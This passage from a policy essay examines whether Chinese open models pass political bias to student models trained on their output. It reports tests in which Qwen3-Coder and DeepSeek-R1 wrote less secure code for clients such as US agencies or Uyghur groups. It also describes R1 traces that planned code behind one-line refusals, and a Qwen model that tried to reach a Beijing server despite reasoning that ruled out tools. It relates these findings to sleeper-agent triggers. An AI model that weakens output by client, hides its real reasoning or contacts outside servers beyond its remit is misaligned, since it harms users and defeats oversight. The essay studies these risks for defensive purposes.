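where the probabilities are per token. Suppose the student gives tokens in Qwen's answers an average probability of about 0.30, up from 0.20 in the earlier release. The score is log(0.30/0.20), or about 0.41. If the same figures for another candidate are 0.25 and 0.22, its score is 0.13, and Qwen is the likelier teacher. Without the earlier release, a high probability might only mean that Qwen's prose is easy to predict. Such comparisons can be very accurate when there is one teacher, but identifying a teacher from the finished student alone is much harder.

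A positive result would show that the student learned from Qwen, but it may have learned only mathematics. Restricting the prompts to Chinese politics would not fully solve this problem, because a student trained on more state media between the two releases would also assign a higher probability to Qwen's stock phrases.

To test a teacher's influence on political answers, researchers need a control student trained on another teacher's answers to the same prompts. For Bolt, NVIDIA could replace the answers from Qwen, Kimi and GLM with another teacher's and measure the gap between the Simplified and Traditional scores again. If the Simplified score rose from +0.05 towards the Traditional score, the Chinese teachers would be responsible for at least part of the gap. If it hardly moved, pretraining would be the more likely cause.

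NVIDIA could start with an easier check by running Ko's statements on the parent model as it was before instruction training. A gap at that stage could not come from the later teachers, but it could still come from a Chinese model, because NVIDIA also puts synthetic text into pretraining. The check should use full-precision weights. Ko tested a release that stores much of the model in 2 bits per weight, and the lower precision may have affected the answers, as it seems to have done with R1-1776.

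## Security threat or ordinary bias

The best evidence for calling Chinese models a security threat comes from programming, because insecure code can let an attacker into a company's systems, while a false answer about Taiwan's status misleads whoever reads it. Three companies have reported that some of these models write less secure code when the prompt names a client Beijing would probably dislike.

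### The same application for two defence contractors

Hirundo, the company that published a less censored Qwen3-Coder, asked the original model to build applications for "a US defense contractor" and then for "a Chinese defense contractor". *ИИ-модель Alibaba создавала уязвимый код для США чаще, чем для Китая* (2026) ("Alibaba's AI model created vulnerable code for the US more often than for China") reports that 70 percent of the American client's applications were exploitable, compared with 59 percent of the Chinese client's. Hirundo's own account, *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026), calls this a 19 percent increase. That figure is the relative increase, and the absolute difference is 11 percentage points.

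Luria also reports that applications for a Hong Kong democracy group were 28 percent more likely to let any user read everyone else's secrets, and that when the prompt also asked for secure code, the US contractor's applications were 27 percent more likely to be exploitable than a neutral customer's.

These results come from one programming task that Hirundo chose out of eleven. At rates of 70 and 59 percent, a tester needs about 145 applications per client to make chance an unlikely explanation for the gap. Chance would become a more likely explanation if Hirundo chose the task after seeing the results. If it had compared the two clients on all eleven tasks and no real gap existed, it would have had a 43 percent chance of finding a statistically significant gap on at least one task at the usual 5 percent level. An outside group could settle the question by choosing the tasks before testing.

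These three gaps disappeared after Hirundo modified the model, and Luria concludes that the model's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party had caused them. The result suggests that the gaps depended on something in the weights, but retraining can also change how a model writes code in ways unrelated to that alignment. A useful control would be to retrain a second copy by the same amount on text unrelated to China. Hirundo's commercial interest in such modifications is also relevant here.

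### Booz Allen's tests of five models

In May 2026, the US defence contractor Booz Allen Hamilton ran a broader comparison, *What's in America's Code?*, which covers four Chinese models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In the main test, the models received the same request with and without a statement that the code was for a US government agency. With that statement, the vulnerability score of Qwen3-Coder's code rose by 130 percent. The scores of MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro rose by no more than 20 percent, Kimi K2.5's stayed the same, and Claude's fell by 18 percent.

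Kimi's results are hard to explain by the model's nationality. It had the lowest overall vulnerability score of the five models, below Claude's, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026). Yet it refused 32 percent of coding tasks on subjects sensitive in China, compared with 80 percent for MiniMax, 54 for Qwen3-Coder, 8 for DeepSeek and 2 for Claude. A model can therefore have political conditioning without writing worse code for the US government.

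Booz Allen's technical appendix lists 3,389 test runs, but because of refusals, the vulnerability scores come from only 1,016 of them. Spread evenly over five models and 27 descriptions of the client, that would be seven or eight programs per combination. Booz Allen repeated important tests up to 15 times, so the main comparison may rest on more programs, but a few unusually bad ones could still change an average substantially.

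The appendix also describes longer "personas" that are not matched pairs. The neutral persona is simply a senior software engineer. The American one works for a defence contractor, follows named security standards and takes pride in "hardened, production-grade code". Comparing the two therefore mixes the effect of the client's nationality with the effect of asking for better security. The 130 percent figure seems to avoid this problem, since the appendix presents it as a comparison between naming no client and adding the short phrase "for a United States federal agency".

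Booz Allen tested whether refusals were specific to China by writing pairs of requests for tools that US agencies might use, one against a Chinese target and one against a Russian one. This is a good design, but the appendix reports that the Chinese models refused the Chinese version and accepted the Russian one in all cases, which is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's mean refusal rate of 8 percent. The appendix also attributes the pattern to "all five vendors", although one of the five is Anthropic.

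One reasoning trace in the appendix can be interpreted less politically than Booz Allen interprets it. When asked for air-defence code, MiniMax cited a rule against assisting with "military or warfare activities" but then wrote the code anyway, with six imports of nonexistent software. An American company could easily have the same rule.

Booz Allen acknowledges that it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws on purpose, but it still recommends banning Chinese models in government and critical infrastructure. The report also promotes the company's own tools for analysing foreign models, which agencies would need more if they accepted its findings.

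### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) has the largest sample of the three. CrowdStrike, an American security company, ran the full DeepSeek-R1 from its weights, so no filter in DeepSeek's own service could affect the answers. It combined 50 coding tasks with 121 descriptions of the client and sent each combination five times, for 30,250 prompts. A judge model scored the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). On 85 answers that a person also scored, the judge model identified vulnerable code with 91 percent accuracy.

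R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 percent of the time when the prompt named no client and 27.2 percent of the time when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. Each rate should be based on 250 answers, so the 8.2-point difference has a standard error of almost 4 points. That would be modest evidence on its own, since about six of 120 descriptions would pass a 5 percent significance test by chance. The better evidence is that CrowdStrike also found that R1 wrote significantly less secure code when prompts mentioned Falun Gong or the Uyghurs.

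R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 percent of cases. In some of these, its reasoning trace contained a detailed plan, sometimes with pieces of code, but its answer was a one-line apology. Naseh and colleagues, by contrast, found mostly empty traces when they asked R1 political questions. A developer who cleaned a dataset by deleting examples with empty traces would therefore miss refusals like those CrowdStrike found, where the trace contains a plan.

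CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests the cause may be emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly on unrelated tasks. Political training might have taught R1 to associate the word "Uyghurs" with something negative, which might then have affected its code. Colville notes in *The Central Military Commission on AI in the Army* that a study in Nature produced emergent misalignment in both OpenAI's GPT-4o and Qwen2.5, so the effect is not limited to Chinese models.

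Nobody has tested this explanation on R1. CrowdStrike's prompts included the Islamic State, and the results for those prompts could help test it. If R1's code was also much worse for the Islamic State, general disapproval of the client would be a likelier cause than anything specific to Beijing's opponents.

### Whether a student model could inherit the habit

None of the three companies trained a student on the models' code. CrowdStrike comes closest, because it also tested DeepSeek's distilled 70-billion-parameter Llama model. It reports that the findings for R1 "largely translate one-to-one" to this student, and that the student's biases were often more extreme.

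This supports the finding by Rager and colleagues that the same distilled model refused a wide range of Chinese political subjects. But CrowdStrike gives no figures for this model. To attribute its behaviour to R1's text, a reader would also need results from the Llama model it was built on, tested with the same client descriptions. One of CrowdStrike's two Western comparison models could be that Llama model, since it has 70 billion parameters and does not write reasoning traces, but CrowdStrike does not name it.

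A student model could learn to write worse code for particular clients only if its training text showed that pattern in some form. Most programming exercises name no client, so a student trained on Qwen's solutions to them would get Qwen's ordinary code, with its ordinary flaws, and little evidence that US contractors get worse code. Training data made from a coding assistant's real conversations would be riskier, because people often mention where they work. Developers commonly filter generated code by running tests on it, but a program can pass every test of whether it works and still leave its administrator page open to the public.

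### The case for a threat

US officials fear that heavy use of Chinese models could gradually align American society with Beijing's view of the world, according to a Semafor report citing CTGT's founder, who has spoken to them. They worry more about the effect of millions of answers than about a single refused question on Tiananmen. Inheritance makes this fear more plausible, because a person who uses an American product has no obvious way to know whether a Chinese model wrote some of its training data.

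Those who hold this view can point to state policy. Chinese law sets political requirements for what models produce, and the leadership wants the models to spread. Webster quotes Xi Jinping's call in July 2026 to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". That same month, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which will be based in Shanghai. Homeland Security Newswire describes the organisation as a way to spread Chinese models abroad, and warns that it could also ration access to them.

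European governments have taken an interest too. Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, which works against foreign influence campaigns, funded *Guided Intelligence* by Colville, Yang and colleagues. The paper examines China's AI strategy and the global information space, with the Qwen family as a case study. Colville also claims to have proof that Alibaba's models give "positive messaging" about China to foreign audiences. If Alibaba trained them to do this for foreigners in particular, China's domestic censorship rules would not fully explain it.

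A model that writes insecure code can also be a security threat without proof that its developer intended harm, because a bank running that code is exposed either way. Adam Meyers, a senior CrowdStrike executive, says in Cyber Daily's *DeepSeek more likely to write vulnerabilities into code requests* (2025) that if a model's performance changes with ideology, "that's not bias, that's a supply-chain risk". Willison, in *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models*, quotes Nathan Lambert on companies that refuse to run Qwen even on their own machines. Because the training data are secret, these companies cannot rule out backdoors in the code it generates, or what Lambert calls "indirect influence of Chinese values on Western business systems".

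This argument is strongest for defence ministries, which plan for what a rival could do, but weaker as a description of what Beijing is doing. Xi called in his speech for "security and controllability" alongside openness, and Webster concludes that the government has not decided how to balance the two. By November 2026 it had moved towards control. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that the Ministry of Commerce has drafted a rule that would ban exports of AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure and might restrict "world-leading" language models. Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without weights. A government that mainly wanted to spread its views through open models would have little reason to make the best ones harder to get, although smaller models would be enough for most labelling work.

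Chinese statements on open models mostly concern development, sharing and safety. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which enforces the country's censorship rules, co-hosted the World Internet Conference in November 2026 with open source as the main theme. Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5* highlights the claim that open source "reflects the magnanimity of traditional Chinese culture". No Chinese official seems to have addressed whether exported weights should carry domestic political rules. DeepSeek did not answer Semafor's request for comment on its model's answers about the Uyghurs.

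### The case that every model carries its maker's values

Other analysts accept the measurements but object to treating China as a special case. *An Analysis of Chinese LLM Censorship and Bias with Qwen 2 Instruct* starts from the position that all models have biases and that most chat models carry Western moral ones. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, discusses CrowdStrike's findings alongside an American model that follows its owner's views. According to Cybernews, Nous Research, which retrained Qwen, argues that every leading AI laboratory has shown political bias at some point.

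American models are also foreign in Rome, Singapore or Taipei. A developer there who replaces Qwen with GPT-OSS as a teacher removes Beijing's influence on the answers but may introduce Silicon Valley's assumptions about religion, free speech or the United States. In Abboud and colleagues' study, Claude's judgements favoured the United States more often when the countries' names were shown. On this view, the sensible response is to test every teacher for the behaviour that matters in a particular product.

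Ivan Zhang, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, recommends treating an open model like any other program downloaded from the internet. Jane Horvath, a lawyer and former chief privacy officer at Apple, told Semafor that the models are "raw materials" and questioned whether banning them makes sense.

The comparison with American models has limits. The Chinese biases are government-mandated, as *An Analysis of Chinese LLM Censorship and Bias with Qwen 2 Instruct* itself points out. An American company can train its model to flatter its owner, but a competitor is free to release one that criticizes him. But if DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi all leave out the same event because of the same rules, a developer who mixes their answers for variety will still be missing that event.

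### The case for treating it as faulty data

A developer can also treat the problem as an ordinary data defect. If a student model gives the wrong date for National Day or loses half the pages about a protest, its training data are defective, and the repair is the same whatever anyone's motive was. Motive can also be a poor guide. Training on censored text skews a model, an effect Ahmed and colleagues call censorship bias, but the censor was targeting readers in China, often years before the model existed.

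This approach suits most of the evidence on inheritance. Replacing the relevant answers removed Gemini's doubts about the date, which nobody attributes to a foreign operation, and it also removed most of the political denials in Conmy's Llama student.

But motive does matter for predicting how a model's bias will change once testers publish their questions. Publication doesn't affect an accidental bias, but a company that wanted its model to pass as neutral could train it on those questions and shift the slant to areas they don't cover. Chinese companies already train against a published standard with fixed refusal rates, so they know how to do this. Developers who expect deliberate evasion will keep some questions secret and write new ones for each release, rather than reuse the same test for years as they would if they expected only accidental bias.

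### Five criteria applied to four behaviours

People disagree about this partly because they use "threat" for anything from a silly answer about Winnie-the-Pooh to sabotage. Five criteria distinguish the cases: whether anyone intended the behaviour, whether an adversary keeps control after release, whether the behaviour has a trigger the user would not suspect, how easily a buyer can detect it, and how much harm it does.

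| Behaviour | Intent | Continuing control | Hidden trigger | Detectability | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Yes, under domestic rules | None over downloaded weights | No, most topics are predictable | Easy | Missing answers |
| Slant | Probably in part | None over downloaded weights | Sometimes, such as the script of the question | Hard without matched pairs | Small per answer, possibly large in total |
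| Lost documents | No evidence | None over a finished dataset | Unknown | Easy if the developer keeps failed records, otherwise hard | Unknown |
| Client-dependent code | No proof | None over downloaded weights | Yes, the client's name | Needs many paired prompts | Exploitable software |

The evidence of intent is strong only for refusals, and that evidence concerns services for the Chinese public. If a Seattle developer's student model inherits a refusal, that is more likely a side effect of a Chinese domestic law than the law's purpose. Slant that appears only for foreign users would be better evidence of a foreign aim. Researchers could look for it by comparing an exported Qwen model's answers with those of Alibaba's service for users in China.

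An adversary loses most of its control over a model once someone downloads the weights. Alibaba, for example, cannot alter a copy of Qwen on another company's server, and it has even less control over a student model trained on Qwen's text. But a developer who generates new training data with each release of Qwen gives Alibaba, and whoever regulates it, another chance to influence the student.

In October 2026, Cohere reported an apparent exception, described in the Indian Express article *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server*. Cohere, a potential rival of Alibaba, asked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a rule for catching malware downloads. The model tried to send a short placeholder text to a server in Beijing, although its written reasoning had ruled out using any tools. The test environment blocked the attempt. Cohere then gave the model the start of a network command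 to complete, and some of the addresses it filled in belonged to Alibaba's servers in China.

Outside researchers offered a more ordinary explanation, that Alibaba probably trained the model on thousands of practice tasks that saved files to its own cloud, and the model learned the addresses. They also objected that Cohere's second test prompted the behaviour instead of measuring how often it occurs. Colville reports that follow-up research found the contact was probably accidental. Even so, developers use Qwen to write examples of tool use, and a student model could copy an Alibaba address from them as easily as it copies a phrase. A text search for Chinese server addresses would find such an address.

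Fox News linked Booz Allen's results to fears of "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a particular input appears. A client's name does resemble such a trigger, since nobody would expect it to affect password storage. But in Hirundo's test it changed the vulnerability rate only from 59 to 70 percent. An attacker who had planted this behaviour would still have to find out which applications were vulnerable and how, and would find almost as many among Chinese clients. The small effect makes an ordinary side effect of training the simpler explanation, though it does not exclude intent, because a small effect is also easier to deny.

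*Detectability.* A reviewer can find a flaw in generated code without knowing why the model wrote it, though Booz Allen reports that many of the flaws it found passed standard scanners and showed up only under more thorough testing. Eoyang, a former Pentagon official for cyber policy, argues in *Does Mythos change cyber risk on Chinese hardware?* that the newest AI models find vulnerabilities so well that a maker of Chinese technology could no longer count on a backdoor staying hidden. The article is about technology products in general. Its argument applies to code that a model generates but not to the model itself, because nobody can yet read billions of weights for a hidden trigger the way a reviewer reads a program.

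A biased judge or annotator is harder to detect than bad code, because nobody can inspect the pages and answers it rejected unless the developer kept them.

Client-dependent code has the clearest potential for harm, but most of that harm has little to do with the client. If 70 of 100 applications for a US contractor are exploitable, removing the gap between clients would still leave 59 exploitable. The same change would lower R1's rate from about 27 to 19 in 100. A company that deploys such code without review has a serious problem wherever the model comes from. The harm from slant is much harder to estimate because it depends on how many people read the answers and whether they believe them. No one seems to have measured that for a student model.

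Only code that varies with the client comes close to what security specialists usually mean by a threat, and there is no evidence that the variation is intentional. Refusals and slant are better described as political bias, even if a state requires some of it. Losing documents during annotation is a possible data fault, but no study has yet demonstrated it in a Chinese model used as an annotator.

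### US policy in late 2026

The US government has restricted Chinese models in some agencies without deciding which of these problems it wants to solve. The Department of War and some other agencies already bar employees and contractors from using them on government systems, according to Booz Allen. In the second half of October 2026, the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, The Indian Express reports. The order also bans the agencies from acquiring those products or third-party services developed using DeepSeek.

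The phrase "developed using" could matter a great deal for inherited conditioning. It clearly covers a product that runs DeepSeek's weights, but it is unclear from the newspaper's summary whether it also covers models trained on DeepSeek's text. If it does, it would cover NVIDIA's Nemotron models, whose training data include answers from DeepSeek-R1, and possibly other companies' models trained on the datasets NVIDIA published. Cohere has separately asked governments to clarify whether their restrictions apply to models that run entirely on government computers.

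The order concerns DeepSeek, but Alibaba's Qwen is the more common choice for building new models. CBS News reports that private companies, including Airbnb and Uber, continue to use Qwen. Semafor described an active debate inside the Trump administration over how to handle Chinese open models, and Homeland Security Newswire summarises Washington's choice as a ban or restrictions. Technology executives such as Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg have defended open-weight models.

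Booz Allen wants the government to block Chinese models by default in federal and critical-infrastructure work. It compares them to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which the United States has spent billions of dollars removing from its telephone networks. It also argues that a ban would be symmetrical, because no leading American model has the approval that China requires of public AI services. The telecoms comparison is imperfect because Huawei could update equipment it had already sold, while Alibaba cannot update downloaded weights. However, removing a teacher model's influence from a finished student model could be even harder than removing a switch, since the student may have to be retrained.

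### Rules based on origin and rules based on behaviour

If Chinese models are a security threat, a procurement officer can exclude them by origin without proving that any particular model is harmful. This is quick, and it makes sense for weapons systems, where a single mistake can do great harm. Excluding models by origin works less well against bias that passes from one model to another.

Hirundo's tests of "decision models", small models that rate whether an AI system should answer a question, search for something or take an action, illustrate the difficulty. In *Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias*, Leybovich (2026) used 496 matched pairs of requests, one about China and one about another country, to compare how strongly such models favour restricting each. On a 100-point scale, Perplexity's model favoured restricting the China requests by 16 points more, Cloudflare's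 by 15.8 and one from vLLM Semantic Router by 23.1. All three are built on Qwen. The gap was −0.2 for an OpenAI model and 5.1 for a Google model.

Perplexity and Cloudflare are American companies, so a rule based on the seller's nationality would cover neither product. A rule based on the origin of the weights would cover both, but not an American model trained on Qwen's text. Google's model, with a gap of 5.1 points, would pass any rule based on origin. A limit on the gap itself would apply to all of these models, and to a student model whose developer never disclosed its teacher models. An agency would want to write its own pairs before adopting such a limit.

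Testing can miss threats because it finds only what someone thought to test for. A model with a planted trigger could pass every published benchmark, and that is a good reason to keep a rule based on a model's origin for the most sensitive systems. Booz Allen proposes a looser standard for private companies, which could use untrusted models for sensitive code if they tested the models independently and monitored them continuously.

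If a company would lose government contracts for naming Qwen or DeepSeek, it has a reason to publish less about its data, and auditors lose information they need. A disclosure requirement that applies to every bidder would reduce this problem. Bidders could be required to name each model used as a teacher, annotator or judge, including American ones, and to report the share of the data that each one wrote or filtered.

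Colville notes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that neither American nor Chinese rules guarantee that the public will hear about serious AI incidents. The Chinese company Z.ai took down its public list of software vulnerabilities found by its GLM-5.3 model and now says it will publish future findings through state databases. A developer that uses GLM models as teachers cannot rely on Z.ai to report a problem.

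A developer who treats inherited political bias as a data quality problem can check teacher models and annotators without any new law. A contract with a data supplier could require the raw outputs and labels that these checks depend on. The same checks would detect an American teacher model that refuses to discuss the king of Thailand, a problem that an import ban on Chinese models would not fix.
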